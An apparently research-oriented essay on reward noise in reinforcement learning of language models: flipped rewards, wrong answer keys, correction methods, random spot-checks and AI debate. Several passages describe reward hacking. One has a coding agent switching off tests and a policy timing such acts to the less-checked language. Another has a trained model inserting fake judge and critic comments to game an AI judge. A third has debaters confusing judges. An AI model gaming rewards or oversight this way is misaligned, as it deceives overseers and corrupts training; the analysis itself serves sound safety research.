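In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported that large language models tolerate a great deal of random error in their rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems, sampling four answers for each. For each question, they reversed the rewards of all four answers with a set probability, giving 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones.

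With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. At 50%, training collapsed. These results broadly fit the theory, because J is 0.2 when 40% are reversed and 0 when 50% are. The theory predicts drift rather than collapse when J is 0, but drift can also ruin a model if the random updates are large enough.

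The policy could not learn which questions had reversed rewards. Lv and colleagues show 150 training steps of 128 questions each, by which time performance had levelled off. Those steps used about 19,000 questions, a third of the collection, so few if any would have appeared twice. The reversals were also unrelated to the questions' content. Six questions pushed the policy towards correct answers for every four that pushed it away.

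The rise from 5% to 72% makes the noise look less harmful than it was. Huang and colleagues measured 64.6% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B with a different set-up, so much of the rise probably came from learning to present answers in the required format. Measured from 64.6%, accurate rewards added about 11 points and noisy ones about 7, so the noise removed roughly a third of the gain. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed.

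Lv and colleagues explain the tolerance differently. They argue that a response with a wrong answer may still contain useful reasoning, so rewarding it does some good. To test this, they ignored the answers and rewarded 40 phrases typical of reasoning, such as "First, I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.2% and then fell as the policy exploited the phrase reward, repeatedly reconsidering its work, even after finding the right answer, until it reached its output limit. The early rise fits their explanation but could also come from learning the format.

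Tolerance for noise also varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of its questions, although J was still 0.4. They attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning and found that it did poorly even with accurate rewards.

They also claim that reversing the rewards of individual answers, instead of whole questions, would only slow learning. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied both kinds of error in code generation in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. When they reversed the rewards of whole groups, Qwen3 8B stayed within about 1 point of the noise-free result at error rates up to 20%, although their confidence intervals allow larger losses. But Gupta and Joshi report that reversing the rewards of only 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

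Normalising rewards within each group is a likely explanation. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, flipping every reward gives 16 zeros, and the advantages remain zero. Flipping only one reward leaves 15 ones and a zero, which gives that correct answer an advantage of −3.87. Individual flips can therefore create large false signals on questions the policy already answers correctly.

### Wrong reference answers

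A mistake in the answer key produces the same error every time. If the correct answer to a question is 12 but the key says 14, the verifier always rejects 12 and accepts 14. Suppose the policy answers 12 in 60% of cases, 14 in 20% and something else in the rest. The verifier then accepts none of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so J for this question is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, even if J for the whole collection is well above zero.

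Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a set of answers that Shao and colleagues had used alongside their random-reward experiments. The answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model being trained, and were all supposed to be wrong. Training on them had still brought MATH-500 accuracy to within about 5 points of the accuracy reached by training on correct answers.

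Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and the original checker had sometimes missed that two expressions were equal. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each question, used a program to compare the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and had GPT-5 judge the remaining cases. They removed the questions whose supposedly wrong answers turned out to be correct, which were 16.4% of the set, and kept 12,769. If only 16.4% of the answers had been correct, a sample of 20 would include eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time, so the filtered set may still contain some correct answers.

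After the cleaning, training on wrong answers gave lower accuracy than clean training, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME problems and 8.5 points on AMC problems. It did no better than rewarding any boxed answer. The accuracy gap grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The policy's average training reward was 149% higher when the answer key contained wrong answers than when it contained correct ones. The untrained model had written those wrong answers itself, so it was already likely to write them again. If a policy gives its most common wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct answer 16% of the time, its average reward is 0.40 when the key contains that wrong answer and 0.16 when the key is accurate. Training with the wrong key then makes that wrong answer even more common.

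This is exploitation, even though it doesn't require a trick that works on every question. The policy's existing habits matched the errors in the answer key, and the updates strengthened those habits. The policy's entropy was 9% lower on average than with clean data. The trained model did better than the untrained one with a single attempt at each problem, but up to 6.1 points worse with several attempts, probably because it tried fewer different solutions.

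Random answers did even more harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced the reference answers with random whole numbers, such as one between 1 and 1,000, accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, even though they stopped the run early. Most groups would contain no match, but normalisation gives a single lucky match a very large advantage, which may teach the policy to guess plausible numbers. The experiment did not test this explanation.

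Changing the algorithm hardly helped. With half the answers wrong, five alternatives to GRPO all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. They included DAPO, Dr. GRPO and a method that corrects rewards using the known error rate. None beat GRPO trained on the same noisy data by more than 2 points on every benchmark.

Zhu and Kang tested the effect of human errors using BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries that should answer them. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372 of the queries, or 62%. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version. The models trained on the original queries scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test set. This is the strongest evidence that ordinary errors in reference answers matter, because nobody designed the errors to match the models' tendencies.

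Zhu and Kang's results differ less from those of Lv and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions do. On MATH-500, reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, and making half of the reference answers wrong lowered it by more than 3. The larger difference is that longer training can average out random reversals but not wrong reference answers. When all the reference answers were wrong, accuracy peaked around step 200 and then declined, whereas training on correct answers kept improving the model until about step 600.

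## Methods that correct for reward noise, and what they assume

A developer who knows how often a verifier makes each kind of mistake can use simple arithmetic to turn its scores into unbiased estimates of the true rewards. Similar corrections exist for preference labels. All of these corrections rely on assumptions about the errors, and some change training less than their derivations suggest.

### Correcting a verifier's marks

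Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. A wrong answer then gets an average mark of 0.1 and a correct one 0.8. Subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.7, the difference between the two averages, turns them back into 0 and 1. Cai, Wang and colleagues call this the *backward correction* in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*:

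corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate).

The denominator is Youden's index, J. In the example, a mark of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a mark of 0 becomes −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The corrected mark then averages (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1)/0.7 = 1 for a correct answer and (0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1)/0.7 = 0 for a wrong one.

The corrected rewards vary more when J is small. With error rates of 40% and 50%, J is 0.1 and the marks become 6 and −4. A small mistake in the estimated rates then changes the rewards a lot.

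The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate, which is 0.2 here. It multiplies each output's score function by 0.2 if the answer was accepted and by 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 if it was rejected. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. Adding 0.7 to both gives 0.7 and 0, which is 0.7 times the true reward. Adding a constant doesn't change the expected gradient, so the average update points in the same direction as the true gradient and is 70% as long.

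But this weight is the observed mark minus 0.8, and subtracting any other constant, including zero, would give the same expected gradient. So when error rates are uniform, uncorrected marks also move the policy in the right direction on average. Cai and colleagues call the uncorrected gradient biased and say it makes the policy learn from the verifier's mistakes, but under their own assumptions its only bias is that its magnitude is too small. They acknowledge in an appendix that the constant doesn't affect the expected gradient, and argue that it still matters in real training with small batches, clipping and a KL penalty.

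### Why normalisation cancels the correction

The backward correction only shifts and rescales the marks. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the shift, and divides by its standard deviation, which removes the rescaling. If a verifier accepts one of four answers, that answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Replacing the marks of 1 and 0 with corrected marks of 1.29 and −0.14 gives the same advantages.

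Cai and colleagues avoid this by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. Their backward correction uses the leave-one-out baseline, while their forward correction uses its weights directly. The forward correction therefore also trains the policy on groups whose answers all get the same mark, which ordinary GRPO ignores. When the verifier rejects every answer to a hard problem, each answer gets a weight of −0.8 and becomes less likely. This may keep the policy trying alternatives, as a high baseline did in Chung and colleagues' experiments.

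Dropping the division also reduces the influence of isolated errors. Suppose the verifier rejects one answer in a group of eight correct ones. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, compared with ±1 for answers in a group with four accepted and four rejected. With the backward correction and a leave-one-out baseline, the values are −1.43 and ±0.82. The mistaken rejection then counts 1.75 times as much as an answer in the evenly split group, instead of 2.65 times.

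### Results with the two corrections

The experiments used four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. With random errors at rates of 10% and 20%, both corrections produced results close to those of training on accurate rewards.

The uncorrected runs learned slowly and also lost accuracy outside mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training on noisy mathematics rewards. With either correction, it stayed within 0.3 points of the original. Uniform errors with a J of 0.7 should only weaken the average update, so the damage probably came from unstable training.

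The next test used a real rule-based checker. A small language model, TinyV, rechecked a random tenth of the rejected answers. These "appeals" restored rewards to answers that TinyV accepted and provided an estimate of the false-negative rate. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Rules only | Rules and appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
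| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat the rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals without the correction lowered the average for three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV also accepts wrong answers. Such mistakes would also inflate the estimated false-negative rate, because the estimate assumes that every answer TinyV accepts is correct.

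A wrong estimate may do little harm, however. When the true false-negative rate was 20%, assuming any rate between 10% and 30% hardly changed the results of the forward correction. This follows mathematically if the rate only sets a constant baseline, and it suggests the gains don't depend on knowing the rate.

Another test violated the assumption of uniform errors. The verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in unusual ones, and it always marked a given response the same way. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. Neither correction can remove the penalty on unusual formats, because each applies the same formula to every mark. The gain of about 14 points over uncorrected training must have another source, most likely the different baseline and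 the missing division. Training on uncorrected marks with a leave-one-out baseline and no division would test this explanation.

### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) applied the backward correction in *Noise-corrected GRPO* to both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They used reward models as verifiers, counting positive scores as 1 and negative scores as 0. To estimate the error rates, they set aside a fifth of the training problems and corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs to code.

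The table shows their results for Dr. GRPO on GSM8K and on APPS, a set of programming problems.

| Policy | Task | Reward model | J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.61% | 74.88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.90% | 73.20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 63.98% | 68.50% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.52% | 59.21% |
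| Qwen3-0.6B | APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.01% | 10.50% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.55% | 8.68% |

The largest gains are 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes the shift, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which was 1.7 for the 6.7-point gain. The optimiser, AdamW, adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels this factor. The main remaining effect is to give the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty. A developer should be able to get much the same effect without estimating any error rates, by lowering the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to about 0.006.

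This explanation fits the paper's theory. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles when the KL penalty is fixed. They conclude that longer training cannot recover the lost accuracy, but a weaker penalty could.

For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues replace the group's standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without noise. They also tested the backward correction with the usual division by the group's standard deviation, which their argument shows is the same as no correction. On GSM8K, this version scored 3.65 points below uncorrected training with one reward model and 0.76 points above it with the other. Because the two update rules are identical, the 3.65-point drop is better read as variation between runs, though they take it as evidence that training needs both parts of their method. The full correction gained 2.7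 and 2.8 points in the same comparisons, which is less than that variation.

Each setting used a single random seed, so chance may also explain part of the Dr. GRPO gains. But in shorter runs with artificial errors, the correction helped in 11 of 12 combinations of noise level and clipping, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The adjusted standard deviation can also magnify mistakes. One of the reward models accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of correct ones. If it accepts one answer in a group of five, the full correction raises that answer's advantage from about 1.8 to 4.4. But the model would accept about one answer on average even if all five were wrong.

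Cai and colleagues assume that error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. El Mansouri and colleagues also allow the rates to differ between questions in their theory, but their experiments use one pair of rates for all questions. Neither method corrects for a verifier's preference for a particular phrase or format. With a single pair of rates, neither corrects for errors that vary by question, such as wrong reference answers. Error rates measured on artificially corrupted answers may also differ from those on the policy's own mistakes.

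### Loss functions for noisy preference labels

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of output y, where π₀ is the starting policy and β is a constant. If m is the preferred output's reward minus the rejected output's, the loss is −log σ(m), the same as for a standard reward model.

If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, *label smoothing* replaces this loss with

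(1 − ε) × (−log σ(m)) + ε × (−log σ(−m)).

*Robust DPO* instead applies the backward correction to the loss:

[(1 − ε) × (−log σ(m)) − ε × (−log σ(−m))] / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.1, each label under the ordinary loss pushes the predicted probability of the preferred output towards 100%. Label smoothing pushes it towards 90%, so no single label can make the model extremely confident. Robust DPO pushes it towards 112.5%, which no probability can reach, but the excess compensates for flipped labels. If the first output is always better, 90% of labels push its probability towards 112.5% and the other 10% push it towards −12.5%, so the average target is 100%.

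Robust DPO and label smoothing have different effects when raters are uncertain. In the Bradley–Terry example, raters choose the plain essay over the ornate one 73% of the time, and flipping a fifth of the labels reduces the plain essay's apparent lead from 1 point to 0.57. With ε = 0.2, robust DPO restores the full 1-point lead, given enough labels. Label smoothing reduces the lead further, to about 0.34, but the plain essay stays ahead with either method.

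Robust DPO guarantees that its average loss equals the loss on clean labels if flips are independent and equally likely for every pair, and the assumed flip rate ε is correct. This doesn't prevent overfitting. A model that can memorise a separate label for every pair can lower the corrected loss without limit by pushing the probability it assigns to each label towards 1, whether the label is right or wrong. The correction also doesn't restore information lost to the flips. When each label carries little information, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%.

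With enough data, uniform label flips may need no correction. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study DPO and two related methods with their ordinary losses. They prove that after a limited amount of training, the model ranks almost all new pairs correctly if the flip rate is far enough below 50%. Quadrupling the number of labels roughly halves the required gap. The proof assumes that inputs with opposite preferences form tight, well-separated clusters in the model's internal representation. It also assumes that the test inputs resemble the training data and that the model chooses between the same two short answers each time, so it doesn't cover a policy that moves towards new kinds of output.

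These losses cannot remove a bias that many raters share, and robust DPO can make it worse. If 40% of raters always choose the ornate essay and the rest follow the Bradley–Terry model, the ornate essay appears 0.25 points better. Robust DPO with ε = 0.2 would increase this undeserved lead to about 0.41 points.

### Learning the most common reward

Another method tries to learn the errors during training. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) divides the range of possible rewards into intervals. A network called the *reward critic* learns how likely the observed reward is to fall into each interval, given the situation, the action and the next situation. The training program then moves the observed reward to the interval with the highest predicted probability.

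A critic that predicts the most common score can correct some errors that averaging cannot. Suppose action A has a true reward of 5 but scores 0 40% of the time, while action B always scores its true reward of 4. A averages 3, so ordinary training favours B. A's most common score is still 5, so a well-trained critic of this kind ranks A above B.

An earlier method by Wang, Liu and Li generalises the backward correction to more than two reward values, but unlike the critic, it needs a separate estimate of how often noise turns each value into each of the others. If the number of intervals is unknown, the program trains several critics with different numbers and chooses between them by how well they predict the observed rewards. Prediction gets harder as intervals are added, until their number matches the real one. Adding more after that makes little difference.

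These methods assume that the error's distribution depends only on the true reward, and that the true reward is the value observed most often. In tests where the errors met these assumptions, the methods achieved at least 95% of the best true reward in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best competing method. But if a verifier rejects 70% of correct answers and all wrong ones, the most common mark is 0 for both, so the critic would score them the same, while ordinary averaging would still score correct answers higher. The critic would also preserve an undeserved reward that a particular output receives every time.

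### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that score the same output. The developer can average their scores or, more cautiously, use the lowest one. Either choice reduces errors that differ between the models, including some made when extrapolating to unfamiliar outputs. But models trained on the same labels tend to share the errors in those labels.

In the example of 40 writing habits, a reward model trained on five labels per habit, with a quarter of the labels reversed, misjudges about 10% of habits. If five models each have their own five labels per habit, a majority vote among them misjudges only 0.9%. Training one model on all 25 labels would reduce the error rate to 0.3%, so splitting the labels among models averages out noise less effectively than pooling them.

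The ensemble helps because its members can disagree. If the policy gets a bonus for a habit only when all five models score it as good, a bad habit will almost never earn one. But all five score a good habit as good only 58% of the time, so the policy also misses many improvements. And if most raters like ornate essays, all five models will probably reward ornament, with no disagreement to reveal the problem.

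### More raters or more items

Having one rater repeat a rating averages out that rater's changes of mood, and using several raters also averages out their differing tastes. Neither method removes a preference that all the raters share.

Suppose each label has a 25% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority of three labels is then wrong about 16% of the time. A single label is worth 0.25 of a clean one by the formula for lost information, and the majority label is worth 0.47. Three labels on three different pairs are therefore worth 0.75 clean labels, about 60% more than a majority vote on one pair. Keeping all three votes instead of only the majority would avoid most of this loss but still cover fewer pairs.

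This comparison ignores the cost of producing the pairs. If a new pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a rating, buying three ratings per pair and keeping the majority gives more information for the same money than buying one rating per pair. Pairs could cost this much in long programming tasks, where each attempt uses a lot of computing time and a rater only reads a short summary.

Robust DPO needs an estimate of the flip rate, the share of preference labels that are wrong, and a small number of repeated ratings can provide one. For example, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters would imply a flip rate of about 16% if every pair had a correct answer and the raters' mistakes were independent. Having two raters judge the same 500 pairs would estimate such a rate to within roughly 3 percentage points, though the estimate would be too low if the raters tended to make the same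 mistakes.

New pairs can also reduce errors that extra ratings of old pairs cannot, such as those a reward model makes when it extrapolates from essays with few quotations to essays with many.

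## Random checks and debate as sampled reward signals

A developer can sometimes afford careful judgement for only a small share of a policy's outputs. The developer can then have a reviewer check a random sample, or train a second model to show a judge the weakest part of each output. Both methods base the reward on a small part of the work, so whether the policy can exploit errors in the reward may depend on whether those errors still average out.

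### Checking a random fraction of outputs

Suppose a reviewer checks each output with probability q. The training program divides the reviewer's mark by q and gives unchecked outputs zero. An output with a true reward of r then gets r/q with probability q, so its observed reward averages r. Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting*. Because the average is correct for every output, the expected policy gradient is the same as it would be with the true rewards.

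The drawback is higher variance. For an output with true reward r, the variance is r² × (1/q − 1), which grows roughly as 1/q. With r = 1, the variance is 9 if the reviewer checks one output in ten, 99 if she checks one in a hundred, and 999 if she checks one in a thousand.

The developer can also score every output automatically and scale only the reviewer's corrections. Suppose a coding agent can switch off a failing test. This act gets an automatic score of 0.5 but deserves a penalty of 1 that only the reviewer would impose, so its true reward is −0.5. Leaving the test alone earns 0. The reviewer checks one such act in a hundred.

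| Penalty if caught | Average observed reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unscaled) | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| 10 (capped) | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 (fully scaled) | −0.50 | 9.9 |

With the full penalty of 100, the average reward is 0.5 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.5, which matches the true reward. But the policy would have to switch off tests about 1,600 times before this average was two standard errors below zero. A developer may therefore cap the penalty at 10 to stop a single check from dominating an update. This cuts the variance by a factor of 100, but switching off tests now gains an average of 0.4 in observed reward while losing 0.5 in true reward. The cap has turned harmless noise into an error that the policy can exploit. With this cap, the reviewer would have to check more than 5% of these acts to make their average reward negative, and 10% to bring it back to −0.5.

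Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, has a similar effect. Suppose half of the 16 outputs in a group switch off a test and the other half earn zero. The reviewer checks none of the eight bad outputs 92% of the time, and each of them then gets an advantage of +1. If she catches one, the penalty of 100 gives it an advantage of only −3.87, and the other seven still get +0.27. Switching off the test therefore has an average advantage of about +0.9, so training makes it more common despite the penalty. Checking one act in ten, with a penalty of 10, still leaves the average at about +0.3. The scheme therefore needs an update proportional to the reward, such as the leave-one-out method.

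A better automatic score reduces the variance without adding bias. If the score already subtracted 0.9 for switching off a test, the reviewer's correction would be only 0.1, which scales up to 10. The standard deviation would then be about 1, as it is with the cap, but the average reward would still be −0.5.

The reviewer can also check suspicious outputs more often, as long as the program divides each correction by that output's chance of being checked. If a monitoring program flags the act and the reviewer checks half of all flagged outputs, the scaled penalty is 2. If the monitoring program doesn't flag it and the act has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being checked, the penalty is 1,000. The average penalty is 1 in both cases. But scaling can't correct the reward of an output that the reviewer never checks.

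### Unpredictable checks and correctable harms

The policy must not be able to predict which outputs the reviewer will check. Suppose half of the tasks are in Python and half in Java, and the reviewer checks 2% of the Python outputs and none of the Java ones. The overall rate is still 1%, so the program multiplies penalties by 100. Switching off a test then earns 0.5 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.5 on average in Python and +0.5 in Java. A policy that switches off a test only in Java tasks gains 0.25 per task in observed reward and loses 0.25 in true reward, averaged over all tasks. Choosing which outputs to check at random after they are finished, with the same probability for every task, prevents this.

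The reviewer must also recognise the act. If she always overlooks switched-off tests in long files, the average penalty for them is zero, however often she checks and however large the penalty for being caught. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that training for human approval concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

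The harm must also be small enough to tolerate until training corrects the behavior. When a reviewer checks one act in a hundred at random, an average of 99 bad acts go unchecked before the reviewer catches the first. If the policy disables tests, a developer can switch them back on and wait for the penalties to make the habit rarer. If it sends customers' private data to a stranger, the average reward is still correct, but the policy might leak data dozens of times before the first penalty.

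Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute see a similar problem in using AI agents to research AI safety. In most fields, later experiments can correct mistakes that reviewers missed. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

### Letting an opponent choose what to check

Random checks are a poor way to find a single flaw in a long piece of work. If one sentence in a 1,000-sentence contract is wrong, a reader who checks ten random sentences has a 1% chance of finding it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method called debate, in which a second model can earn reward by finding the flaw and showing it to the judge.

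In the basic version of debate, two models see a question, state their answers, which may be the same, and take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and each model trains to increase its chance of winning. The method relies on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which would make honesty the best strategy.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits, using as the judge a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The player arguing for the true digit won against every false digit on 88.9% of images. The pixels that competing players chose were therefore much better evidence than random ones, at least in a game where neither player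 could lie about a pixel.

### Why the losing side gains from confusion

Debate gives the models some control over the noise in their rewards. Suppose a debater has a probability p of winning and can make an argument so confusing that the judge decides by coin toss in a fraction λ of cases. Its chance of winning becomes

(1 − λ)p + λ/2 = p + λ(1/2 − p).

The debater's chance of winning rises if p is below one half and falls if p is above it. With p = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, it rises from 20% to 35%, while the opponent's falls from 80% to 65%. The side with the weaker case therefore gains from anything that makes the judge less reliable, such as ambiguous terms or long digressions.

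When the judge guesses at random, the noise in the reward is drawn afresh each time, but the resulting errors do not average to zero. A debater who defends a wrong answer should get a reward of 0 but gets 0.5 on average. Training can therefore reinforce confusing arguments even if the judge favors neither side.

Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, in which a player who is behind may start a large, risky fight. Suppose the player expects to lose by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and so has a 2% chance of winning. If the fight changes the expected loss to 12 points and the standard deviation to 20, the chance of winning rises to 27%. In a debate, a risky move may be a lie, or it may be a subtle argument that turns out to be important.

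They suggest that judges could give graded scores between −1 and 1, with the opponent receiving the opposite score. A risky move that lowers a debater's average score would then be a bad choice even if it made winning more likely. But the losing side would still gain from confusing the judge if, for example, a clear defeat scores −0.6 and a debate that the judge can't follow scores 0 on average.

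### A human judge with random errors

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that debate can work even when human judgements are random. They treat the human as an *oracle* that answers yes or no to any question. Each answer is an independent random draw, so asking the same question twice can give different answers.

The method is for long arguments or calculations that people could check step by step, but only with a great deal of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first describe a simple protocol for human answers that are not random. Debater A states the result and the situation halfway through the calculation. Debater B picks the half that contains a mistake, A states the situation halfway through that half, and so on. Twenty rounds narrow a dispute about a million steps to a single step, which a person can judge.

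Irving and colleagues had already identified that randomness creates a problem for this halving method. A dishonest debater can choose random outcomes that are each plausible but together almost impossible. If a calculation includes 100 coin tosses, the debater could claim that every toss came up heads. No single toss would look suspicious, but the chance of 100 heads in a row is about one in 10³⁰.

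Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed other protocols for random answers. Under certain assumptions, the honest debater needs computing time proportional to at most T log T for a problem that takes T steps to solve directly, and the number of questions for the human doesn't grow with T. They call the method *doubly efficient* because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the human. The honest side is more likely to win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also formalised the main theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

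Repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. If the honest side wins each debate two times out of three, the majority verdict of 51 independent debates is right more than 99% of the time. Repetition also makes a single disputed judgement more reliable. About 100 independent answers are usually enough to tell whether people say yes to a question 50% or 70% of the time, regardless of the length of the calculation that produced the question.

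Brown-Cohen and colleagues list shared human mistakes as an open problem, because repetition cannot remove them and debaters may learn to steer towards the questions that people misjudge. Another open problem is an argument so complicated that even the dishonest debater doesn't know where its flaw is, so the honest one may be unable to point it out.

### Human errors in unknown places

One proposed extension assumes that human answers are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may choose any set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total, and replace the human answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every set of replacements Bob could choose.

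Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace ten answers. If Alice's claim depends on one question, Bob replaces that answer and wins. If she has eleven arguments that each prove her claim and share no questions, at least one will survive.

Bob can't list in advance every question he would reject, so the protocol saves a copy of him at the start and asks the copy whether to reject each question as it comes up. Testing the copy on randomly drawn questions shows whether it rejects more than the limit allows.

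The main objection is that ε is hard to measure, because for many important questions nobody has a reliable answer to compare with the human one. Larger teams of experts could spend more time on a sample, but they may make the same mistakes. A developer could instead increase ε until the debates stopped producing useful answers, then reduce it slightly. That would show roughly how large ε can be while debates remain useful, but it wouldn't measure how often people are wrong.

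The error rate also depends on which questions come up. People may be wrong on only 1% of everyday questions, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate towards that 1%, just as a policy can move towards outputs that a reward model misjudges. The rule can also be too strict. If less than ε of the questions are about a specialised topic, Bob can replace all the answers on it, and Alice may be unable to defend even a true claim.

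### Adding noise to simulated debates

Noise can also help debaters learn, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*. They studied repeated games in which a player chooses from a huge number of possible sentences. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks the best reply to the opponent's past moves is predictable. Adding a random amount to each reply's value before choosing the best one makes the player less predictable.

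Chen and colleagues measure *regret*, the reward a player loses compared with always using the best single reply. When the random amounts come from a suitable distribution, regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √(T ln N). Without the noise, no efficient method can in general avoid regret that grows with √N. If N is 2¹⁰⁰, √N is about 10¹⁵, while √(ln N) is about 8.

In early experiments with small simulated debates, noisy feedback improved the outcome in some scenarios. The experiments tested whether noise helps a debater choose better arguments, not whether a trained policy can exploit it. The added noise comes from the same distribution for every reply, so it favours none of them on average.

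### Debate training with a language-model judge

Google DeepMind later tested whether debate reduces exploitation during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

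In the single-policy version, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In the debate version, Bob reads the solution and writes a critique before the judge decides. The same model plays Alice and Bob, and the judge doesn't change during training. The researchers used reference answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

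The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each solution. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the remainder. Averaging eight verdicts reduces only the random part of the judge's error, by a factor of about 2.8.

In the single-policy runs, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to add comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. This is clear evidence of exploitation, which the eight verdicts per solution did not prevent.

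In the debate runs, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Her peak accuracy on separate validation problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the single-policy runs and 77.3% in the run with reference answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of reference answers.

The two-point gain is less certain than the difference in later training. Kenton and colleagues ran the single-policy version three times, debate four times with slightly different settings, and the reference version once. They calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent. They also chose each run's peak and measured its accuracy on the same validation data, which makes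 all the peaks look somewhat too high. The steadier accuracy matters more in practice, because a developer without reference answers would not know when to stop training.

### How the critic exploited the judge

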